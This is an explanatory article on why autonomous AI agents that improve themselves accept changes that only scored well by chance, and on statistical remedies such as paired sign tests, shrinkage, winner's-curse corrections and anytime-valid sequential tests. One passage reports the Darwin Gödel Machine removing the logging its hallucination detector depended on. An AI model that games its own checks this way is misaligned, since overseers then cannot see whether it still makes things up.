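# Why autonomous agents overreact to noisy performance signals, and how the statistics of online experiments can restrain them

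## How an agent acts on a measured score

An autonomous AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies and researchers now use such agents to improve recommendation systems, training scripts and even the agents' own instructions. The agent tries a change, checks a score, and keeps or drops the change. Because the score is partly due to chance, some of the changes it keeps are no better than what they replaced, and some are worse. Companies had the same problem earlier with human analysts who ran online experiments, or A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to two random groups of users. Statisticians worked out ways to limit these errors.

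The loop has four steps.

1. The agent proposes a changed version (the candidate) of whatever is now in use (the incumbent).
2. It measures the candidate on an evaluation set, a finite collection of tasks or users, and gets a score.
3. An acceptance rule compares that score with the incumbent's. Either the candidate takes the incumbent's place, which is a promotion, or the agent discards it.
4. The result goes into a record, and the agent reads the record before it proposes the next change.

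The simplest acceptance rule is the greedy rule, which promotes any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Some self-improving agents add a second validation set or an occasional human check, but *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that most of them still run the greedy rule unattended, round after round. A promotion is false if the candidate would do no better than the incumbent over all tasks of the same kind.

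Step four separates the loop from an ordinary experiment. A lucky result in a single A/B test leads to one pointless launch, but in a loop it also shapes the next proposals, so the agent may go on to refine an idea that never worked. Lindon, who works at Netflix, warned in *ERCIM News* that such false discoveries steer an agent towards hypotheses built on noise.

### Two settings

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models, that run the loop on YouTube's video-ranking system. An offline agent activates every five minutes. It proposes changes to the ranking model, trains the changed versions and scores them on a proxy, a quick measure such as prediction error that stands in for what the company cares about. Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates, assigns live traffic to the best few, ends experiments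 that have fallen in the ranking and records the user metrics in a shared journal. Both agents read the journal before they act again. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with between one and ten when engineers ran them by hand.

The effects it looks for are tiny. A new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.03% to 0.09%. Another change made training four times faster and moved the same metric by −0.01%, with an interval of −0.05% to +0.03%, which includes zero and so is consistent with no effect.

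People still review an agent's work before a change reaches all users. At YouTube, an engineer supplies the first idea and reviews the final metrics. The agent in *AgenticRecTune* (2026), another system for tuning recommendations, writes the code for a live test, schedules it and collects the results, but a user must review the test before it starts. With *AutoLR* (2026), engineers choose which candidates go to a live test and approve any full rollout. These reviews are weakened by the fact that the reviewer mostly sees candidates that scored well, and they scored well partly by luck.

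An agent that edits its own instructions can run the whole loop without a reviewer. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes one that controls a simulated robot arm. The language model in control stays fixed, and the agent can change only part of the text that model reads: a short set of behavioural rules and measured facts about the arm and its tools. A proposing model uses the failed attempts to rewrite that part. The procedure then runs the validation tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new, and adopts the new text if it passes at least three more episodes and is no less safe. When the proposing model writes another candidate, its input includes the results of the last two. In Andrej Karpathy's public project autoresearch, a coding agent follows the same pattern to edit the training script of a small language model.

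Agents now do a large share of the work that makes up such loops. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate. Success also varied by type of task, with agents completing 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished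 models), according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

None of these figures counts decisions to keep or discard a version. OpenAI said in September that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. But a delegated task lasting several hours can involve many small choices between versions, and it seems unlikely that anyone would review them all.

### How much of a score is luck

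Suppose an agent scores versions of itself on 200 pass-or-fail tasks to estimate how often each version would pass across all tasks of that kind. The 200 tasks are only a sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different score. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same version may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Sampling noise is the variation in the score from these two causes.

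The variation between runs is larger than many published comparisons allow for. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A steady total can also hide many changes in the results of individual tasks. Yang and Xu scored one unchanged version of their robot's text three times on 51 tasks and got 30, 30 and 31 passes, yet 20 of the tasks flipped between pass and fail.

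The standard error gives the typical size of the noise in a score. For a version that passes half of 200 tasks, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If two such versions are each tested on a separate set of 200 tasks, the noise in both scores contributes to the difference between them, which has a standard error of about 5 points.

A paired comparison does better. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so a hard task counts against both and drops out of the difference. Suppose the results are these:

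| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 84 | 16 |
| Incumbent fails | 24 | 76 |

The incumbent passes 100 of 200 tasks and the candidate passes 108, a lead of 4 percentage points. The two versions get the same result on 160 tasks, so only the other 40 are evidence of which is better. The candidate wins 24 of those and loses 16.

If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss that moves the candidate's lead up or down by one task. The standard deviation of the lead after 40 such tosses is √40, or about 6.3 tasks. Out of 200 tasks, that is about 3.2 percentage points, which is the standard error of the paired difference. The candidate's lead is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

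A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this good if the null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. A fair coin gives 24 or more heads in 40 tosses with probability 0.13. This calculation is a one-sided sign test, also called an exact McNemar test in this setting, and *SAGE* (2026) bases an acceptance rule for self-improving agents on it. To meet the usual threshold of 0.05, the candidate would have needed 26 wins, a lead of 6 points.

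The p-value of 0.13 means that about 13% of candidates exactly as good as the baseline would score this well or better. It is not the probability that this candidate is no better than the baseline. That probability also depends on how many of the agent's ideas are good, which can't be determined from the 200 tasks.

An agent using greedy acceptance disregards all of this and promotes the candidate, because the rule requires only 21 wins out of 40. If the two versions are equally good, each comparison is like a fair coin toss. They tie 20–20 about 12.5% of the time, in which case the incumbent stays. Each version wins half of the remaining 87.5%, so the agent promotes an equally good candidate about 44% of the time. If it tried ten such candidates, scoring both versions afresh each time, it would replace its incumbent a little over four times on average and be no better off.

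Working loops accept worthless edits at rates of the same order. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) mixed edits that changed nothing of substance into their loops' proposals, and greedy acceptance let through 36% of these edits. Their batches held 40 tasks, and small batches tie more often, which lowers the rate. Yang and Xu's rule requires at least three extra passes instead of one, but it still accepts a worthless candidate about 28% of the time.

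A stricter rule has less power, which is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose the candidate is truly 4 points better, so that it wins each of the 40 disagreements with probability 0.6. An agent using the sign test at the 0.05 threshold would promote it only 32% of the time, compared with 87% under greedy acceptance. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, would take a true gain of about 8 points or, with the 4-point gain, an evaluation set of about 770 tasks. In Yang and Xu's robot experiments, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power was even larger, at 14 to 25 points. A candidate that a strict rule rejects on a small evaluation set may therefore well have been an improvement.

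An agent can reduce the noise without collecting more tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired differences between language models and recommends drawing several answers to each question. How much this helps depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging over repeated answers lowers the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Averaging removes only the randomness in the model's answers, so it does not correct for a set of problems that happens to suit one version.

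Many people who evaluate models still skip these steps. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, criticizes the literature for treating an evaluation as a fixed measurement and leaving out the error bar, even though one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. An agent that treats each score as exact makes the same mistake much more often.

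### Four errors, and how they differ from gaming a metric

The 44% figure applies when an agent tests one candidate, looks at the data once, and conditions don't change. Real loops differ from this in four ways, and each adds a separate error.

- Selection: an agent that scores many candidates and keeps the highest will tend to keep a lucky one, whose true quality falls short of its score.
- Repeated looks: an agent that checks a running test again and again, and stops when the result is favourable, gives chance many openings where the test allowed for one.
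- Many decisions on the same data: the more candidates an agent tries on one evaluation set, the more of them pass by luck, and its later proposals may come to fit the quirks of those particular tasks.
- Changing conditions: if users, traffic or tasks shift while the agent is measuring, it can take the shift for the effect of its own change.

All four can occur even when the metric is good and the agent is sincerely trying to improve what it measures. Lindon makes this point about agents that run experiments at a company like Netflix. Because they are optimising for an answer, these agents peek at accumulating data, launch follow-up studies on borderline results and report the outcomes that survived, all without intending to.

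Gaming a metric is a different failure, in which an agent raises the score by some route that bypasses what the score was supposed to track. One example, cited by So and colleagues, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on, so the detector could not show whether the agent had stopped making things up.

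Testing on new tasks usually shows whether a candidate won by luck or by gaming the metric. A lucky candidate's lead shrinks or disappears, because the luck does not carry over. A candidate that games the metric will often keep its lead, since the trick works on the new tasks as well. Larger samples and stricter tests therefore help an agent that is chasing noise, but they don't protect against gaming, because a gamed improvement passes any significance test given enough data. To catch gaming, someone has to look at what the candidate does.

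## Why the best-scoring option disappoints, and how shrinkage corrects the estimate

An agent usually has several candidate changes to choose from. Suppose it writes eight changes to the incumbent, scores each on 200 tasks and keeps the one with the largest lead. Suppose also that all eight are exactly as good as the incumbent, so every measured lead is noise, with the standard error of 3.2 percentage points from the paired example above. The eight leads will average close to zero, but the agent acts on the largest. The largest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is 1.42 on average, so the top-scoring candidate will appear to beat the incumbent by about 1.42 × 3.2, or 4.5 percentage points.

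This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from competitive bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs. Decision analysts call a closely related problem the optimizer's curse.

### Why the highest score is too high

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the bell curve. Write V for an option's score and μ for its true value, and assume that each score is right on average. Call the option with the highest score the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

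V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(winner) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no option has a higher score than the winner. The last expression averages zero, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever noise can make the wrong option win.

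The excess grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. With two worthless candidates, the better one appears to gain 1.8 points. With four, the best appears to gain 3.3, and with ten, 4.9. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then wins more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated three evenly spaced options. When all three are equal, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. A gap of one standard error between neighbours lowers this to 0.54, and a gap of two lowers it to 0.21. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one, so the excess shrinks more slowly than they first reported. When an agent's ideas differ by a point or two and are measured with 3.2 points of noise, the excess is close to its maximum, which occurs when all the options are equally good.

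An option with an inflated estimate can still be a good choice, as *The Optimizer's Curse* (Gelman, 2026) points out. If an agent must deploy one of eight equally noisy candidates and knows nothing else about them, its best choice is the one with the highest score. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures the quality of a choice by regret, the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. In its simulations, picking the highest raw average gave the lowest regret at every effect size where the choice mattered. But an agent can usually keep the incumbent instead of deploying a candidate, and an illusory gain of 4.5 points can make a costly or risky switch look worthwhile.

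The figure of 4.5 points assumes that the eight errors are independent, which would require new tasks and a new run of the incumbent for every candidate. An agent could instead score all nine versions once on the same 200 tasks. The incumbent's luck on those tasks then raises or lowers all eight leads together, so it does not help any one candidate stand out. If every pair of versions disagrees equally often, the incumbent's luck accounts for half the variance of each lead. Only the other half affects which candidate wins, so the winner's expected lead falls to 4.5/√2, or about 3.2 points. Candidates that are minor variants of one another share more of their luck, which lowers the expected lead further. However, one unlucky run of the incumbent can make all eight candidates look like improvements.

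### Storing the incumbent's score or measuring it again

A lucky score can also affect later rounds. Suppose an agent stores the score with which each incumbent won its place and requires the next candidate to beat it. It tests 100 candidates in turn, all exactly as good as the first incumbent, and scores each version once on new tasks, with no ties. It promotes candidate number k only if that candidate has the highest of the k + 1 scores so far. Since equally good versions are equally likely to be on top, the probability is 1/(k + 1), and the expected number of promotions is

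1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

Each candidate that wins by luck sets a higher score for the next one to beat, so false promotions become rare. A run of 1,000 candidates that are no real improvement would produce only about 6.5 false promotions.

An agent that measures the incumbent again in every round loses this protection. At the 44% rate calculated earlier for paired comparisons, it makes about 44 false promotions in the first 100 rounds and about 44 more in the next 100. Yang and Xu's robot procedure has the same weakness, though its rate of false promotions is lower.

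Storing the winning score also makes later improvements harder to detect. After those 100 candidates, the stored score is the highest of 101 and lies about 2.5 standard errors above the incumbent's true level. A single version's score on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the stored score is about 9 points too high. A new candidate that is truly 4 points better has roughly a 10% chance of beating it, compared with an 87% chance of beating the incumbent if the agent reruns both versions on the same tasks. The loop may therefore appear to have run out of improvements when it is rejecting better candidates because of one lucky score.

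Researchers have studied the same choice in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by making random changes and keeping those that score well. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple algorithms can do much better with stored scores than with re-evaluation, even when noise corrupts a constant fraction of all evaluations. The usual intuition, described in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013), is that re-evaluating a solution smooths out noise but takes more computation. However, re-evaluation adds a second kind of mistake, in which an unlucky score for the current solution lets a worse one replace it, and worse solutions are easy to generate near the optimum. According to the 2024 paper, a stored score that is too high does less damage because a solution that truly has that score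 is not far away.

That last argument may not apply to an agent whose incumbent's score is 9 points too high when each new idea adds only a point or two. Such an agent could rerun the incumbent on new tasks every round and average the results, excluding the score that got it selected. The average would settle near the incumbent's true level. A lucky candidate can still beat an accurate estimate of the incumbent, so the agent also needs a better estimate of the candidate's gain.

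### Shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage treats a measured gain as partly luck and discounts it. The size of the discount depends on how large real gains usually are.

Suppose the true effects of an agent's candidates have mean m and standard deviation t, and that measurement adds independent noise with standard error s. The measured gains, x, then have variance t² + s², of which only t² comes from real differences between candidates. So if a result lies some distance from the mean, a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of that distance is real on average:

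estimate = m + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (x − m)

If the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, the shrunken estimate is exactly the average true effect of all candidates with a measured gain of x. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of true effects before seeing x is the prior, and the distribution after seeing x is the posterior.

The candidate from the first section had a measured gain of 4 points, with a standard error of 3.2. We assume that the agent's ideas have no effect on average (m = 0). If true effects typically vary by 1 point (t = 1), the fraction is 1/(1 + 10.24), or 0.09, and the estimated gain is about 0.4 points. If they vary by 2 points, the fraction is 0.28 and the estimate is about 1.1 points. Unlike the p-value of 0.13, the model also gives the probability that the candidate is better, which is about 65% when t is 1 point and about 75% when t is 2.

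Shrinkage does not make an agent restrained by itself. With m = 0, a positive gain stays positive however much it shrinks, so an agent that promotes every candidate with a positive estimate behaves exactly like a greedy one. The formula changes decisions in three situations:

- Switching has a cost. If a change is worth making only for a true gain of 1 point or more, the 4-point result justifies it when t is 2 but not when t is 1.
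- Candidates have different amounts of data. With t = 2, a gain of 5 points on 50 tasks shrinks to about 0.5, while a gain of 3 points on 800 tasks shrinks to about 1.8.
- Most ideas do harm. With m = −1 and t = 1, a measured gain of 4 points gives an estimate about half a point below zero. The measured gain would have to exceed 10 points before the agent should expect any improvement.

### Estimating the prior from past experiments

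An agent can estimate m and t from its own record, a method called empirical Bayes. The average measured gain of past candidates estimates m. The variance of those gains estimates t² + s², so subtracting the known s² gives an estimate of t². If the measured gains of 50 past candidates have a standard deviation of 3.8 points and s is 3.2 points, then t is about √(3.8² − 3.2²), or 2 points.

Fifty experiments give only a rough estimate of t. The variance of 50 measured gains has a standard error of about 20%, so values of t from 1.1 to 2.7 are within one standard error. Berman and colleagues warn of the same weakness when an experiment compares only a few options. They also note that pulling every option's estimate towards the common average undervalues an option that is truly far better than the rest.

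The record must include the candidates the agent discarded. If it includes only promoted candidates, their inflated scores raise m, and the prior reproduces the bias it was meant to remove. The past candidates should also resemble the new one, since the effects of small wording changes are a poor guide to the effect of a new training method.

### Measuring the winner again

The agent can do without a prior by testing the winner on new tasks, where its score is right on average. Combining this score with the first one would bring back part of the bias.

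If the number of tasks is fixed, reserving some for this second test makes the agent's choice of winner less reliable. If two candidates differ by 4 points, the agent picks the worse one about 10% of the time with all 200 tasks and about 19% of the time with 100. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, estimated this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Choosing the best site from half the data lowered the chosen site's true earnings effect by $514 on average, more than a quarter of the effect achieved by choosing from all of it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also objects that splitting the data selects a "noisy winner".

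Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by using each part of the data both to choose and to measure. Chou, Gray and colleagues (*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, 2025) use it at Netflix to estimate how much a rule for choosing winners would have gained over past experiments. They divide each experiment's users into several groups, pick the winner with one group left out, and measure it on that group. They repeat this for every group and average the results. The estimate is slightly low because each choice uses a little less data than the real decision would. Without this separation between choosing and measuring, the winner's curse shrinks as each experiment gets larger, but adding experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

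### Correcting for the fact of having won

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that needs neither new data nor a prior. A candidate wins only if it scores above the runner-up, so a winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Their conditional estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this truncated distribution. The estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

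Suppose the winner leads the incumbent by 4.5 points, with independent errors of 3.2 points. If the runner-up's lead over the incumbent is zero, the conditional estimate is about 4.1. The estimate falls to 1.6 if the runner-up leads the incumbent by 2.7 points, and to about −9 if it leads by 4. A near-tie is weak evidence about the winner's true value, and the method can produce an estimate that no one who knew the agent's usual results would believe.

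*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates the conditional approach in a way that shows the same difficulty. At a threshold of 0.1, the approach accepts the winner only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the runner-up's. It would therefore accept neither of two excellent candidates with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002.

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It computes a wide interval that almost certainly contains the winner's true value, whichever option wins, and then applies the conditional correction within that range. In the near-tie above, this raises the estimate from −9 to about −5, which is still hard to use. The hybrid method improves the intervals much more. When they selected neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones by the later incomes of children who grew up there, the average 95% interval was 21.5 percentile points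 wide under the conditional method and 3.6 under the hybrid. The uncorrected intervals were 1.1 points wide, but they did not account for the selection.

Their JOBSTART analysis shows that a disappointing follow-up is not always caused by the winner's curse. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites showed a loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other JOBSTART sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The effect in the follow-up really was different, perhaps because the new sites lacked San Jose's close ties to local employers.

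No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues compared several in simulations based on the testing platform Optimizely, assuming that 82% of the tested versions had no effect. With few versions, a form of cross-validation had the least bias and shrinkage had the smallest squared error. The raw scores were still best for choosing the winner. Berman and colleagues also warn that removing bias usually adds variance, which can leave a company unable to tell whether a new version beats the current one.

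Shrinkage seems the best everyday estimate for an agent with a long record of similar candidates, because it requires no extra tasks and gives believable numbers even when candidates are nearly tied. A new measurement is safer when the record is short or a promotion would be hard to undo.

### Does a Bayesian estimate need a correction for selection?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that selecting a candidate for its score does not change how much that score should be shrunk. Anyone who already knows the score x learns nothing more about the true effect θ from the fact that the agent selected the candidate because of x. In symbols, p(θ | x, selected) = p(θ | x). With m = 0 and t = 2, a gain of 4.5 points shrinks to about 1.3 whether the agent tried one candidate or eight, as long as their errors are independent.

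In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) checked this at Meta by simulating 10,000 experiments and keeping only those that passed a significance test. The raw estimates for these winners were too high on average, while the shrunk estimates were centred on the true effects. The prior was exactly the distribution that generated those effects.

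If the prior is wrong, part of the winner's curse remains. All eight candidates in the opening example were worthless, so the correct t was zero. An agent that assumes t = 2 would still estimate the winner's effect at 1.3 points on average, which is much closer to the truth than 4.5. A prior estimated from data can also be wrong. Andrews and colleagues tested empirical Bayes intervals in simulations based on the neighbourhood data, where the true effects did not quite follow a normal distribution. The share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% in some commuting zones to over 80% in others.

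Dawid's argument also assumes that the analysis includes everything that affected the selection. Mudd and colleagues contrast a company that tests many different changes, for which a good prior is enough, with one that tests a single change several times and analyses only the tests that passed. An agent that resubmits the same edit until it succeeds, and records only the successful score, is like the second company. Shrinking that score is not enough, because the estimate also has to account for the failed attempts.

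### Hybrid shrinkage

A normal prior has particular trouble with rare large successes. With t = 2, a candidate that really gains 20 points, and measures 20, shrinks to 5.6. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this by letting the width of the prior vary between experiments. In the version that Meta's researchers worked out for everyday use, with m = 0, the fixed t² in the shrinkage formula becomes (x² + t²)/4. A large measured gain therefore widens its own prior and shrinks less. For t = 2 and s = 3.2, the two methods give these estimates:

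| Measured gain (points) | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

This protects real breakthroughs, but it protects lucky outliers just as much. If the normal prior is correct, a measured gain of 10 points reflects a true gain of 2.8 points on average, and the hybrid estimate is more than twice that. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, ordinary shrinkage was the most accurate method when its prior was correct. When true effects had many more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, and the hybrid did better than either.

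Meta's researchers also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that the company had repeated on new users, measuring how far each estimate was from the repeated result. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The raw 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, according to the 2025 paper, so in this set shrinkage improved the estimates but not the intervals. An agent would need similar repeated tests to find out which form of shrinkage suits its own candidates.

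## Why repeated checking creates false wins, and tests that allow it

An agent can compare two versions before all 200 results are in. It could score both on 40 tasks, calculate a p-value, and stop if the candidate is significantly ahead. If not, it scores both on another 40 tasks and checks again. This can look like a simple way to avoid unnecessary tests. One psychologist tested subjects in batches and checked the effect after each. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes her recollection that it "seemed like saving money". She later disowned her team's finding that "power posing" has benefits.

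Statisticians call repeated checking "peeking." When two versions are equally good, a p-value below 0.05 is rare at any single look, but the risk of seeing at least one grows with every extra look.

### How fast the error grows

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which counts a large difference in either direction. These rates apply when the looks are equally spaced and there is no real difference.

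| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Half of these errors favour the candidate, so an agent that looks five times would promote a worthless candidate about 7% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

With a 5% chance of error at each look, five independent looks would produce at least one error 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), and ten would do so 40% of the time. The actual rates are lower because the looks share data. For example, the lead after 80 tasks includes the results of the first 40.

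The overlap slows the growth of the error but cannot stop it. Suppose the agent finds nothing significant and next looks when it has 100 times as much data. Then 99% of the data is new, and the chance of a significant result is at least 4.9%, whatever the earlier lead was. After k further looks with the same spacing, the chance of avoiding an error is at most 0.951ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows. The error rate climbs slowly at the bottom of the table because each of these looks needs 100 times as much data as the last.

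Software that checks after every observation can still reach a high false-alarm rate. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions, with up to 5,000 observations of each, and tested after every new pair. One standard test raised 57 false alarms and another raised 64.

### Planned looks

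A group sequential test fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one, so the chance of a false positive over the whole experiment stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, a p-value of 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten.

The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, its p-value threshold rises from about 0.000005 to 0.041. This amounts to requiring the same lead, measured in tasks, at every look. The table below applies both versions of the test to the 200-task example, assuming that the two agent versions get different results on about 8 of every 40 tasks.

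| Tasks scored | Lead needed, unadjusted test | Lead needed, Pocock | Lead needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| 80 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 120 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 160 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 12.9 |

With O'Brien–Fleming, the agent can't stop after the first 40 tasks, because 8 disagreements can't produce the required lead of 13, but the final requirement is barely higher than for a single look. Pocock's boundary allows earlier stops but requires a final lead about three tasks larger. The candidate from the first section, with its final lead of 8 tasks, fails under either boundary.

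Pocock illustrates the stricter final threshold with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above the threshold of 0.0158, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

Real experiments rarely keep to an exact timetable. Alpha spending allows for this by fixing how much of the 5% false-positive risk the test may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of falsely crossing it for the first time equals the amount of risk released since the last look. A look planned for 50% of the data can then take place at 53%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used this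 method. The trial stopped after 174 of its 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, with a p-value of 0.004 against a threshold of 0.0125.

The guarantee still depends on stopping at the planned maximum. If an agent narrowly misses the threshold at its last planned look, then writes 100 more tasks and checks again, it takes an extra look that the thresholds don't cover.

### Always-valid p-values

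Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define a p-value that stays correct under any stopping rule. If there is no real effect, then for every threshold s and every rule for choosing the stopping time T,

P(p at time T ≤ s) ≤ s

The agent may look as often as it likes, stop when it likes, and extend the experiment after a near miss.

Johari and colleagues build such p-values from a mixture sequential test. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which some assumed effect makes the data more probable than no effect does. Since nobody knows the true effect in advance, the test averages the ratio over a range of possible effects. If those follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the measured lead is x with standard error s, the average is

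Λ = √[s²/(s² + τ²)] × exp{τ²x² / [2s²(s² + τ²)]}

The test rejects the null hypothesis once Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% significance level. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far (or 1, if Λ has never exceeded 1).

For the candidate with a lead of 4 points and a standard error of 3.2, choosing τ = 4 gives a Λ of about 1.0, which is no evidence either way. For Λ to reach 20 on 200 tasks, the lead would have to be about 11 points, compared with 6.3 for a single two-sided test.

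The spread τ resembles the prior in shrinkage, but a poor choice does less harm because it only slows the test and the error rate stays controlled. In Johari and colleagues' simulations, a τ that was off by a factor of ten lengthened the average run by less than 5%, and one that was off by a factor of a thousand doubled it.

The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true effect. At each moment, the interval consists of the effects that the test has not rejected. After 200 tasks in this example, it runs from about −7 to 15 points, while an ordinary 95% interval runs from −2 to 10. The extra width lets people watch the interval shrink and stop when they choose. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Adobe's commercial testing service,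 which offers such intervals.

### Testing by betting

The mixture ratio Λ is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes negative, and averages at most 1 at any stopping time if there is no real effect. In that case, it behaves like the wealth of a gambler playing at fair or unfavourable odds. Such a gambler is unlikely to become rich, so a large value of Λ is evidence of a real effect.

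PACE, ZayxShawn's proposed acceptance rule for self-improving agents, implements this in a few lines of code. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate wins at most half of the disagreements.

1. Start with a wealth of 1, and fix a betting fraction λ between 0 and 1.
2. Score the incumbent and the candidate on the same task. If both pass or both fail, go on to the next task.
3. If the candidate wins, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ. If it loses, multiply the wealth by 1 − λ.
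4. Promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so the agent promotes a candidate when wealth reaches 1/α = 20. Seven straight wins bring wealth to 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, just short of the threshold, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 1 in 256 chance of winning its first eight disagreements.

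In the 200-task example, 24 wins and 16 losses leave a wealth of 1.5²⁴ × 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.26. With a more cautious λ of 0.2, it is 1.2²⁴ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.2. Both are well below 20, so the incumbent stays. The final wealth does not depend on the order of the results, but the decision can. If the candidate had won its first eight disagreements, the agent with λ = 0.5 would have promoted it at that point, before observing any of the 16 losses.

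### Why the error stays below 5%

The bound comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For the betting test, the proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the candidate wins each disagreement with probability q, where q is at most ½. A wealth of W becomes, on average, W × [q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = W × [1 + λ(2q − 1)]. Since 2q − 1 is zero or negative, wealth does not grow on average.
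2. Let the agent stop betting the first time its wealth reaches 20, and hold that amount from then on. Holding does not raise the average either. After any number of disagreements, the average wealth is therefore still at most 1.
3. Let P be the probability that the wealth has reached 20 by then. Those runs alone contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and no other run can subtract from it, because wealth is never negative. So 20 × P ≤ 1, and P is at most 5%.
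4. The argument works for any number of disagreements, so it also covers an agent that never decides in advance when to stop.

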